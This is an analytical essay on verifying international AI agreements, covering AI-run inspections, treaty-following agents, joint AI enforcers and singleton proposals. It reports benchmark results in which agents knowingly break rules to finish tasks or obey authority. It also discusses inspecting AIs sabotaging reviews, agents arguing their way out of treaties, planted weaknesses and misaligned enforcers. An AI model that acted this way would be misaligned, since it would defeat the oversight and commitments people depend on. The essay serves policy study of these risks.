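
Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions, many of which depend on people. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers or visit sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such visits anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

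### Inspectors that forget

Inspectors who can read A's research code may also learn how to copy it. This trade-off between transparency and security makes arms control rare. Petrie and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which human inspectors could examine records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. They suggest that an AI agent could in future replace the inspector, with much stronger guarantees that it would pass on only its main conclusion.

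In a version of this idea on Scher's list, an AI system would read all the code at companies that might carry out forbidden research, along with experiment logs and documents, and would report only findings about compliance. Scher informally ranks this first among the 12 measures for monitoring declared organisations.

Combined with a flexHEG device, an inspection could work like this:

1. A and B choose a model, its instructions and a list of yes-or-no questions, and each side tests them.
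2. The model runs inside A's data centre on a device that proves to B which model it is running.
3. The model reads A's code and records.
4. The device sends B the answers and nothing else.
5. The device erases everything the model read.

Each yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit of information, but those bits add up. If B could choose a new question after each answer, 20 questions could narrow the size of a training run to one part in a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often B could ask them.

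Scher identifies two unsolved problems: how outside inspectors can know that the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing system does its job well. The system might lack the necessary skill, A's staff might manipulate it, or it might sabotage the inspection for reasons of its own. Automated tools already look for bugs and security flaws in code, but that experience doesn't show how they would perform against a government that wanted to mislead them.

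Erasing everything also makes disputes harder to settle. If the model flagged a breach and A denied it, B would have no evidence to show anyone else. A and B could store a sealed record that they could open only by agreement, but A's secrets would exist outside its control, and A could refuse to open the record. They could also run a second model on the same files, but it might make the same mistakes.

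Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor these systems more closely than human scientists, with fewer legal and moral objections. But the systems are also easy to copy and easier to hide than people.

### What is ready and what is only a design

The most detailed recent assessment is Ansari's, from April 2026. It rates 20 methods on a four-point scale, using published research rather than new tests:

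| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections of data centres, cloud companies' records, power monitoring, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Software that checks a chip's location, a register of chips |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG statements, off-switches in hardware |
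| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several states approve them cryptographically |

The methods that a treaty between rivals most needs are generally the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, making it harder to require the new hardware everywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says some of the research must be done in sequence, so extra money would not speed it up much.

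Some AI chips already have trusted execution environments, but their designers built these to keep cloud customers' data private, not to resist an owner who can take the chip apart. Ansari thinks perfect protection is unnecessary because, although a state's laboratory might break into a few chips, breaking into thousands would be very expensive, and a well-designed enclosure would show inspectors evidence of tampering. Nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle.

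A and B could start with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think these could provide some assurance with little preparation, and they expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical methods until those improve substantially. Devices attached to existing chips might arrive sooner than new chips. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, though it does not address undeclared sites.

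### Promises about what an AI system will do

A limit on chips does not help B if A already has a much more capable AI system. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use such a system to threaten their survival, and so reduce the risk that a frightened rival would attack first.

Expensive gestures of goodwill are not very convincing, because if A planned to dominate B, it would gladly make them to gain time. A deposit that A would lose by breaking its promise is better, so Patell and Guest suggest that A could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if A attacked. But after a very large jump in power, losing the chips might not be enough to deter A, and the same is true of a deposit in a smart contract.

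The strongest option discussed is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make the feared action very difficult or impossible. A could guarantee that its AI systems lacked certain capabilities, such as designing devastating new weapons. These skills may emerge as a system becomes generally more capable, so A's engineers would have to remove them. Alternatively, A could guarantee that its systems would never use these skills, even if their operators asked, but developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.

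B would also have to believe that A's known systems had these limits and that A had no other systems. Checking for other systems would again mean searching for hidden chips. The limits are hard to check without revealing how A builds its systems. Anyone with full access to a model can often undo its safety training cheaply, so A would also need to prove that nobody had altered the model after the inspection. Petrie and colleagues' hardware might help, but even a carefully limited system could contribute to ordinary science that A later used to build weapons.

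Any guarantee also has to survive the next generation of AI. If A's system helps build its successor, the successor might lack those limits. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help with AI development unless the next one carried the same guarantee. The protection would then pass from one generation to the next, just as the Airlock keeps a contract within its terms by checking every step.

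This works only if each step is extremely reliable. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. The rule also doesn't stop A's own engineers from building a system without the AI's help.

Patell and Guest warn that a working version would be dangerous. Developers reduce the risk of accidents partly by being able to change an AI system's goals, and this mechanism would deliberately remove that ability. If the people who wrote the first guarantee had made a mistake, every later system would help preserve it.

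## Could AI agents refuse to break a treaty when their own government orders it?

The strongest guarantee that Patell and Guest discuss would remove dangerous abilities from A's AI systems. Another approach would leave those abilities in place but limit which orders the systems accept. A's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own once given a goal, would obey every order from their government except an order to break its treaty with B.

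### Why a lawless agent weakens a promise

A state can act only through its agents, who today are mostly people. When state B signs a treaty with state A, it relies partly on A's officials and soldiers to carry out the terms. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argued in 2022 that AI agents indifferent to the law would make promises about the future less credible.

Suppose A has promised B half of its future resources. If A's government tells an AI agent to make the country as rich as possible, the agent could set up companies with no formal link to the state and pay their profits straight to A's citizens. The money would never reach the treasury, so B would have nothing to claim, even though no official had decided to cheat. If B expects this to happen, it has less reason to sign.

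*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls such agents "henchmen" and explains why they might break treaties more readily than human officials. Some officials would refuse an illegal order on moral grounds or leak it to the press. Others would worry about foreign sanctions or prosecution under a later government. An AI agent may have none of these concerns, and it may be better at hiding what it did. Even a government that intended to keep its word would suffer, because B could not tell whether A had ordered a breach or A's agents had chosen it themselves.

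In 2025 O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed a general remedy, *law-following AI*, in which developers design advanced agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal. O'Keefe and his colleagues draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable for it, which stops employers from profiting by having others do harm for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) derives a similar rule from agency law, under which developers train an agent to be loyal to its user except where an action would be illegal.

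Agents that obey A's domestic law would not protect B much, however, because A's legislature can change that law. B needs A's agents to follow a text that A cannot change alone.

### The treaty as a reference text

A *treaty-following AI* agent obeys its operator unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. A and B would agree on the text and ensure that all the relevant agents on each side followed it by design. The treaty could look much like any other, but because an AI agent can search thousands of pages before it acts, it could also be far longer, with separate rules for individual military bases or data centres.

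A and B would remain the only parties to the treaty, which would impose no legal duties on their agents. The agents would use its text to limit which goals they accept and how they pursue them. They could therefore treat the text as binding even if it did not legally bind A and B.

*Treaty-Following AI* hopes to overcome three obstacles to agreements about AI:

- **Intrusive monitoring.** Inspections can reveal military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman found. If A's agents reliably refused to breach the treaty, B would have to check how the agents were built but could watch much less of what they did.
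- **Future benefit-sharing.** A leader's promise to share the proceeds of AI later runs into the commitment problem. Agents designed to follow the treaty might make such a promise almost irrevocable.
- **Loopholes.** A, or its agents, could look for actions that satisfy the wording of the treaty and defeat its purpose. A treaty-following agent would take the purpose into account.

The argument about benefit-sharing is the least convincing. Refusal can prevent a forbidden act, but state A can break a promise to pay state B by doing nothing, which leaves A's agents no order to refuse. The treaty would have to instruct A's agents to make the payments, or forbid them to spend B's share on anything else. The article mentions treaties that compel action, but its definition of a treaty-following agent covers only refusal.

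### Who is responsible for what the agent does?

If one of A's agents breaches the treaty anyway, B will want to hold A responsible, but it is unclear whether current law would allow this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which existing technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

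An agent skilled at legal argument could also use this gap to escape the treaty. It could reason that treaties bind states, and that it is neither a state nor legally a representative of one. The simplest fix is a clause that names the agents the treaty covers.

A broader solution relies on the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty.

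| Article | When conduct counts as the state's own | How it could cover A's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state acts | A's law makes the agent an organ, or the agent depends on A completely |
| 5 | The law gives an entity governmental powers | A authorises the agent to issue export licences |
| 7 | An organ or empowered entity exceeds its authority or disobeys | The agent ignores its instructions while doing official work |
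| 8 | Someone acts on the state's instructions or under its control | A gives the agent its orders and can stop it |
| 11 | The state adopts the conduct as its own | A accepts responsibility for the agent's acts |

According to the Commission's commentary, a state acts only through what people do or fail to do. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that this requires only a small amount of human involvement, which a person deploying the agent would supply. Some lawyers disagree, so A and B would be wise to settle the point in the treaty. The article advises against making agents legal persons under international law, because this would add another party to a deal between two states and blur A's responsibility.

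### One order, read under the Vienna Convention

Suppose the treaty limits the computing power that each side may use "to train AI models". According to its preamble, the limit exists to prevent either side from gaining a decisive lead. A has used up this year's allowance. Its defence ministry orders an AI agent to have a finished model write a hundred million mathematical problems with solutions, which engineers will use next year to train a better model. The ministry's lawyers argue that running a finished model is not training.

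Before acting, the agent could reason about the order in writing. It would look for provisions that might apply, compare plausible interpretations, consult further sources if the text was unclear, and estimate how likely the order was to be a breach. By default, it would use the rules of interpretation in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention:

1. **Ordinary meaning (Article 31(1)).** Engineers usually use "train" to mean adjusting the numbers inside a model. Writing problems doesn't do that, so this step favours the ministry.
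2. **Context (Article 31(2)).** The agent reads the rest of the treaty and any related agreements. An annex says that preparing data for training counts towards the cap, but its examples all concern cleaning existing text. This is weak evidence against the order.
3. **Object and purpose (Article 31(1)).** If the cap left out this kind of work, either side could use it to pull ahead. Where two readings are possible, interpreters should prefer the one that allows the treaty to have its intended effect. This counts against the order.
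4. **Later agreement and practice (Article 31(3)).** B has always counted such work towards its cap, and A never has. They share no common practice, so this step settles nothing.
5. **Negotiating records (Article 32).** The agent may use these to confirm its conclusion or resolve an ambiguity. They show that B asked to include machine-written training data and that A's negotiators replied that the annex already covered it. This is strong evidence against the order.

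The agent puts the chance of a breach at 85%. If the treaty lets agents accept a risk of up to 10%, the agent refuses and suggests waiting for next year's allowance.

Without the negotiating records, the agent would find the decision much harder, and A would have an interest in the result. A government lawyer in that position often looks for a defensible reading that favours the government, whereas a judge is supposed to look for the best one. *Treaty-Following AI* doubts that states would deploy agents that gave no weight to their interests. A's agents and B's agents could therefore apply the same treaty sentence differently.

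A strict limit on risk does not completely solve this problem. If A issued 20 orders, each with an independent 10% chance of being a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 88%. A could also split one order among several agents, one to write the problems, another to solve them and a third to store the results. Each might conclude that its part was lawful.

A government could also mislead an agent by planting false sources. In 2025 researchers found a network that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian news articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A could similarly fill the internet with documents suggesting that both powers had always left machine-written data out of the cap. A and B could restrict the agents to an authenticated archive of treaty practice, but they would have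 to agree on what went into it.

### The same order with a special tribunal

The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation are only defaults, so A and B could define "train" themselves and set up a tribunal to resolve cases the definition didn't cover. If the tribunal had already ruled that machine-written training data counted towards the cap, the agent would find the ruling and refuse the order without working through the five steps. If there was no ruling, the agent could suspend the order and ask for one.

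The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases to give the agents more guidance before a real dispute arose. *Treaty-Following AI* favours tying the agents to human judges in this way because it would make eccentric interpretations less likely. The judges could also adapt the treaty to new technology without an amendment.

However, a tribunal shifts the fight over what the rules mean to a fight over who appoints its members, as happened with the Honduran court that set aside the ban on re-election. A state can also disable a tribunal whose rulings it dislikes. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new appeals. If that happened to A and B's tribunal, their agents could follow its old rulings but would have to settle new questions of interpretation on their own.

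### How well do today's agents read and follow rules?

AI systems can already produce respectable legal arguments. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, where students argue a fictional case in international law. The briefs received average to superior scores, and a few were almost perfect. The judges found them clear and well organised but weaker in legal analysis.

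Language models can also give plausible answers without using the right method. Two legal scholars, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, asked language models about rules of customary international law, which depend on how states behave and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave reasonable answers, but further questioning showed that they had not used that method and had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. B could therefore read an agent's written reasoning and still not know why the agent had accepted an order. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) concludes that training on very large amounts of text is not enough to prepare language models to analyse ordinary meaning, the starting point of Article 31.

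An agent that understands a rule may still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, which anyone can run, in 97 simulated workplace scenarios where the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a required approval. Nobody was available to grant an exception, so the agent could comply only by stopping and reporting back. The researchers varied where the rule appeared. In some runs, they also told the agent to keep going until it had finished and sent it back to work if it stopped early.

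| Where the rule appeared | Violations in ordinary runs | Violations when told to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents usually knew about the rules they broke. When agents told to finish the task broke a rule in a document, the rule had appeared in the agent's view before it used any of the task's tools in 98.3% of cases. In a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it 89% of the time. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking the rule.

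These results matter for A and B because a treaty is a rule in a document and the ministry's order is a user's instruction. Lee and colleagues did not train the models to put documents first, as treaty-following would require, and did not test any closed models. When told to finish, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs, while GLM 5.3 did so in 1.0% (two of 194). GLM 5.3's result is encouraging, but a treaty-following agent with a 1% failure rate would still commit about ten breaches a year if it received 1,000 forbidden orders.

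Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied what happens when someone in authority wants an exception to a rule. They had 12 models, ten of them open, act as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant's standing instructions included an environmental regulation, and suppliers that met it cost nearly twice as much as those that didn't. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the penalty for breaking it. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

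When the regulation was worded neutrally and a manager had authorised the assistant to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty. This resembles a ministry telling its agent that government lawyers have approved an order. An urgent deadline reduced compliance even more, to 9% or less for every model when the wording was neutral and the fine was small and unlikely. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked raised compliance, but only one model recovered fully.

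Okamoto and colleagues also found that mentioning a penalty could reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always followed the regulation when it was worded as a requirement with no stated penalty. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in only 34% of runs, apparently because it treated the fine as a price. Treaties often describe the consequences of a breach, so A and B might do better to leave these out of the text their agents read.

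In this study gpt-oss-120b was among the most compliant models, although it had the worst record in *Unfinished-Bench*. The tasks were different, but some of the gap may be because the regulation was part of the model's standing instructions here. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also tests for agents that knowingly break a constraint to meet a performance target.

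Closed models have this difficulty too. With the urgent deadline, neutral wording and small fine, compliance fell to zero in both that Okamoto and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that today's agents are probably too brittle for its proposal, which is meant for more capable agents that may arrive in the near to medium term.

### A government that can replace its agents

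More reliable agents would not be enough to prevent a breach, because A's government chooses which agents it runs. It could retrain them on a different text, buy new ones, pass the order to a contractor or ask human engineers to do the work. In 1955 South Africa's government needed new laws and five more judges to get the court it wanted, whereas A would only need to update its agents. The argument for holding A responsible also depends on this control. Article 8 applies because A can direct its agents and cut off their computing power.

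B therefore has to check from outside that A's agents still follow the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts this, but argues that treaty-following removes the problem of officials ordering the agents to break the treaty and creates the problem of how B can know that the agents still follow it. The new problem may be easier, since B could test a model once and then confirm that nobody had altered it.

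The article suggests comparing the models in A's data centres with an approved version. A and B could also monitor electricity use for signs that an agent was doing more computation than its written reasoning showed. They could require every agent to connect to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of the agent's legal judgments with those of an independent AI agent.

These checks cover only the agents that B knows about. According to the article, many states would probably struggle to hide data centres, though Koopmanschap and Barten were less confident of this. Running a finished agent also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a hidden site too small to break the cap on training could still run agents that ignored the treaty.

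Another difficulty is that new versions of A's agents may lack the limit. The treaty could require A's AI research agents to build it into their successors, much as Patell and Guest suggest. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that this might give AI systems more access and authority than most states would tolerate, and that a misaligned system could abuse it. A and B could instead lock approved models against any changes, but then engineers could not repair them.

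A may also have a reason to build agents that are slightly less reliable than B believes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI that can only cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and one that can also defect. If others can see the choice, choosing the restricted AI makes a promise to cooperate credible. In the model, users can prefer a restriction that occasionally fails to a perfect one, as long as others still respond by cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent whose restriction failed 5% of the time would earn its user an average of 3.1 instead of 3 against a partner who kept cooperating, while the partner's average would fall to 2.85.

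The restricted AI also leaves its user open to exploitation by people who kept the unrestricted kind. In Ao and Wu's main model, this gradually makes cooperative people rarer, until nobody wants the restricted AI. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted AI, everyone may adopt the restricted kind, though in other possible outcomes the selfish keep their advantage. The predicted decline may not apply to two governments, since they are not a large population whose members copy whatever works best. But A and B could use the same remedy and deploy treaty-following agents only as long as each could verify the other's.

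Even if the agent were perfectly reliable, A could lawfully leave a treaty that allowed withdrawal. Once A gave notice and the notice period ended, the treaty would no longer apply, and the agent would carry out the order it had refused. Until then the agent would keep refusing, so B would have the whole notice period to respond, unless A had secretly replaced the agent as soon as A decided to leave.

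## Would rivals hand enforcement to an AI they build together?

A's government could secretly replace its treaty-following agents because it owned them. An enforcer that A and B jointly built and owned would not have this weakness, but each side would have to give up some of its power to create it. How much a government would give up depends on what it expects to happen without a deal.

### What a deal is worth to each side

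In Forethought's model, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each side values an outcome at the base-10 logarithm of its units. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing 0, so if *p* is A's chance of winning, racing is worth 4*p* to A and 4(1 − *p*) to B. A would be equally happy with a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units, and B with 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. At even odds, both amounts are 100 units, a fiftieth of what each would get from an equal split.

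A accepts an equal split as long as log 5,000, which is about 3.7, is at least 4*p*. That holds until A's chance of winning reaches about 92.5%. The same condition for B holds as long as A's chance is at least 7.5%. The least that each side would accept changes with the odds:

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
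| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but they could still reach a deal if both were very overconfident. If A and B each believed they had a 90% chance of winning, each would demand at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 would cover both. The talks would fail if both were more than 92.5% sure of winning.

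The last column of the table is the surplus, which Forethought shows tends to shrink over time. Suppose A's chance is 80% today, and new evidence in a year will move it to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units now. In a year it will be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

A may still want to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, A would get 5,789 units today and an average of 6,148 next year. But next year's share is uncertain, so A values it no more than a guaranteed 6,091 units, and B values its prospects next year at 3,759. B can therefore offer A 6,150 units now and keep 3,850, which leaves both better off than if they waited. Signing now gains them little in this example, because they would still share all 10,000 units if they signed a year later. The larger drawback of waiting is the chance that one side wins before they sign.

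This argument assumes that either A or B could win the race. Patell and Guest point out that a power seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to keep the harm from its rivals' retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If neither A nor B could do that, racing would be less of a gamble and the deal would be worth much less to both.

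### Four ways to enforce the split

Once A and B have signed, the one that pulls ahead can go back on its promises. The most conventional remedy Forethought considers is to keep the two powers growing at a similar pace. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate on a small scale. This works if each side can observe the other's resources, if no single breach is decisive, and if both care enough about future cooperation.

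The two sides could make a breach less likely to be decisive by staying vulnerable to each other. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences for this reason. A and B could each leave the other some means of disabling its AI systems, so that a cheat would need a much bigger lead to gain from breaking the deal. But a power might be able to secretly build whatever it needed to break away. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the threat of retaliation stopped working once a single breach had an even chance of bringing permanent victory.

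A could also let an AI system control its retaliation. A leader who has already lost may see no point in striking back, and a rival who knows this has less to fear. A system that would retaliate regardless makes the threat credible. The Soviet Union built a crude precedent, Dead Hand, to launch nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Forethought suggests that an AI version could match its response to the size of the breach. Each power could even install AI systems able to damage its own country badly enough to make cheating unprofitable, and let the other side inspect them.

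B would have to confirm that A's system really would punish A, which is difficult. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might make binding promises to each other, notes that a commitment device is easier to trust when it is simple enough for outsiders to see how it works. A tripwire can be that simple. A system that weighs the seriousness of each breach before choosing a punishment improves on Dead Hand in that respect, but it is much harder for B to check.

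If A and B built the enforcer together, B would not have to rely on a system A had made alone. Forethought imagines an impartial military that is strong enough to deter either side and commanded by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers and commanders, partly because every power would compete to capture or influence such a force. AI systems that both sides had designed might resist capture, and their motives might be easy to verify. Forethought claims only that this is possible in principle.

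A more modest joint enforcer would only judge, leaving punishment to A and B. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an arbitrator that AI systems build together to check whether each means to keep its promises. Because they all take part in building it, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. The arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the systems it judged and become more capable as they did. That would be expensive, and the parties would pay for it only while the deals it made possible were worth more than it cost. They might need it only until they had made most of the valuable commitments.

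The remaining option is to merge some of the two countries' functions so that each depends on the other. The early members of what became the European Union did this with trade policy and competition rules, and many later adopted a common currency. One aim was to make war between them less thinkable. Merging makes leaving harder but does not prevent it, as Britain showed when it left in 2020.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that a leading American AI developer and a leading Chinese one combine their staff, knowledge and intellectual property in a new laboratory. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to disarmament because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose the technology's medical,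 scientific and economic benefits. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the two countries could share the model without either falling behind.

Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal, a government might share its second-best model and keep its best one secret. They answer that the joint laboratory must always be the best in the world, so that its users know they are at the frontier. That works only if neither government runs a better project in secret, and researchers who had worked at the joint laboratory would know how to start one. The two countries would also need roughly equal shares of the computing power that runs the finished models. This is much the same promise as the cap on computing power, and the article does not explain who would enforce it.

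Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because A and B could combine several methods. One of its doubts is that leaders might find an AI enforcer too strange and untested to accept, even if it were sound in theory.

### Giving up weapons for good

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short and openly speculative essay, goes further and suggests that rivals might permanently hand their weapons to an AI system. It credits the main idea to Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. The ancient Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growth and the fear it caused in Sparta.

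The argument has five steps:

1. Armies are expensive, and rivals would save money by disarming together. They don't, because nobody can hold an armed neighbour to a promise not to exploit a disarmed one.
2. Inside a country the state solves this problem by punishing people who break contracts. Groups of states have sometimes built an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of armed force.
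3. Rival powers have never trusted a global institution enough to do the same. They might trust an AI system if it came with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.
4. A and B would then do better to exchange their *hard power*, the ability to coerce others by force, for the best terms they could get than to go on competing.
5. Small agreements would lead to larger ones, because each power would rather take its weapons off the table for ever than leave the balance open to a future challenge.

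The result would be a *singleton*, a single holder of hard power over the whole world. Unlike an empire or a dynasty, it would have no external rivals and would not die, so it could remain in control indefinitely.

Incompatible goals would not necessarily prevent a deal. Suppose A and B want opposite things, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. War is then worth 48% of the total to A and 32% to B. Both would do better with a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of getting everything and B a 40% chance. *Freeing Thucydides* makes an exception for rivals who value each other's losses for their own sake, since they would not see the destruction as a drawback. The lottery also needs an enforcer, because the loser would still have an army and could fight rather than accept the result.

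The fifth step is the weakest. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did not grow into a wider settlement. They may be a poor guide, though, because they had no shared enforcer, and a system that already monitored one kind of weapon could probably take on another with little extra effort. But a power that expects to become stronger has a reason to delay a permanent deal, or to demand a larger share for signing one. A power that expects its own values to change may also prefer to keep some options. *Freeing Thucydides* allows that the parties might leave some areas open, such as cultural change, if they valued a flexible future.

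The two powers would also have to hand over their forces without giving either one an opening to attack. They could take turns in small batches, like the renewals that Petrie and colleagues suggest for locked chips. Suppose each starts with 100 units of military strength and gives the joint force 10 units per round:

| Rounds completed | Joint force | A's own force | A's and B's forces combined |
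|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 140 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| 6 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Military strength rarely adds up this neatly, but the order of events matters. After four rounds the joint force can defeat either country alone, but the two together can still overrule it. After six rounds it can defeat both together. If A and B stopped after the fourth round, they could hold each other to the deal and still change it by agreement. *Freeing Thucydides* expects them to continue through the last round in the table.

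### Who checks the enforcer?

Before B gives up any weapons, it has to know that A has not planted a weakness in the joint system. A's engineers might hide one during training, and B's inspectors could not rule this out by examining the finished model. Any tool B uses for the inspection needs checking too, as does any tool used for that check. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that this regress is a problem, but argues that B needs only enough assurance to prefer the deal to the alternative, which may be very bad.

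Forethought's model allows a rough test of this reply. Let *s* be the chance that A has rigged the enforcer, which would leave B with 1 unit, and let *w* be B's chance of winning the race. B prefers an equal split if

(1 − *s*) × log 5,000 ≥ 4*w*

If B had a 50% chance of winning the race, it would accept up to a 46% chance that the enforcer secretly belonged to A. At 80% it would accept only about 13%, and at 90% less than 3%. Two evenly matched powers could therefore accept a joint enforcer despite serious doubts about who controlled it, while a clear favourite would need to be almost certain that the enforcer didn't secretly belong to its rival.

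These figures treat a rigged enforcer as no worse than losing the race. A misaligned enforcer could be much worse, because it would hold both countries' weapons and might leave them with nothing. Under logarithmic utility, no finite prize compensates for that risk. A race might also end with a misaligned system in control, so the comparison depends on which path gives engineers more time to get alignment right.

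It isn't clear how well any inspector could judge such a system. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that years of work have not fully explained how the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* produce its behaviour, even though biologists have mapped all the connections between them. The essay predicts that anyone judging another system's honesty would have to rely partly on its history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. *Freeing Thucydides* gives a more optimistic account, in which very capable AI systems could train a successor together, examine each other's internal workings and keep the finished model in joint custody. Joint custody would make later tampering harder, but it would not remove a flaw already in the model.

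Political leaders would also have to accept the deal. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that by then they will rely on AI for their economies and armies, so the systems they already trusted would negotiate the deal, explain its advantages and perhaps enforce it. This would make leaders more likely to accept it, but it would remove an independent check. If A's and B's AI advisers had been trained by similar methods and shared a flaw, both might recommend the same bad deal, and nobody in either government would be able to notice.

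### War before trust

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies the commitment problem to a power about to build a superweapon, whose rival has a reason to attack first. One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* similarly objected that, as the stakes rise, each side may find the risk of losing intolerable and go to war before anyone has built a trustworthy enforcer. The reader asked why AI should improve cooperation faster than it increases the danger of one side taking everything.

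*Freeing Thucydides* concedes that faster change makes promises harder to trust, but argues that it also pushes rivals to negotiate, since each would want to settle while it still had something to bargain with. Powell's work on preventive war suggests that the outcome depends on how fast power shifts. If one power could be hopelessly outgunned within months, verification would have to be ready before the shift began. Ansari's estimates imply that chips able to count their own operations will not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. Advanced AI might speed up that work, but the same AI might also give one side its lead.

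Governments may have more time than this suggests. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. A rival might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would also need a guarantee only for those years, which is much easier to provide than permanent disarmament.

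But intentions can change as well as capabilities. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*. A government that is sincerely peaceful today may have different leaders by the time it gains the advantage, and having so much power might change what its leaders want. A joint enforcer would help because it would restrain A regardless of who governed A.

### Whose deal would it be?

In practice a few officials would negotiate for each side, although A and B have so far each acted as a single person with one set of interests. The 5,000 units would go to whoever the terms named. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could seize everyone else's share and make that permanent. The settlement would reflect who held hard power when it was signed.

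Leaders have often enriched themselves through treaties, but they have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to carry out the terms, and those people could strike, desert or rebel. A joint AI force would remove much of that leverage. It could also protect each government against its own population, since the treaty might define a revolution as a breach. No constitution or treaty has been able to prevent people from replacing the whole political order, but such a force might.

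The surplus calculation doesn't rule this out. Two dictators who split 10,000 units between themselves would gain as much over the race's 100 units as two democracies that shared the money among all their citizens. Ratification by a legislature or a referendum would help if it happened before the enforcer took control of any weapons.

### Sign early or wait?

Forethought gives other reasons for signing early besides the shrinking surplus. While neither side knows who will win, each has to propose terms that it could accept as the loser. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea to think about justice, asking what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. Once A learns that it is ahead, the terms will depend on bargaining power. Early deals should also leave at least two independent powers, so that people could compare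 two systems and no single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone.

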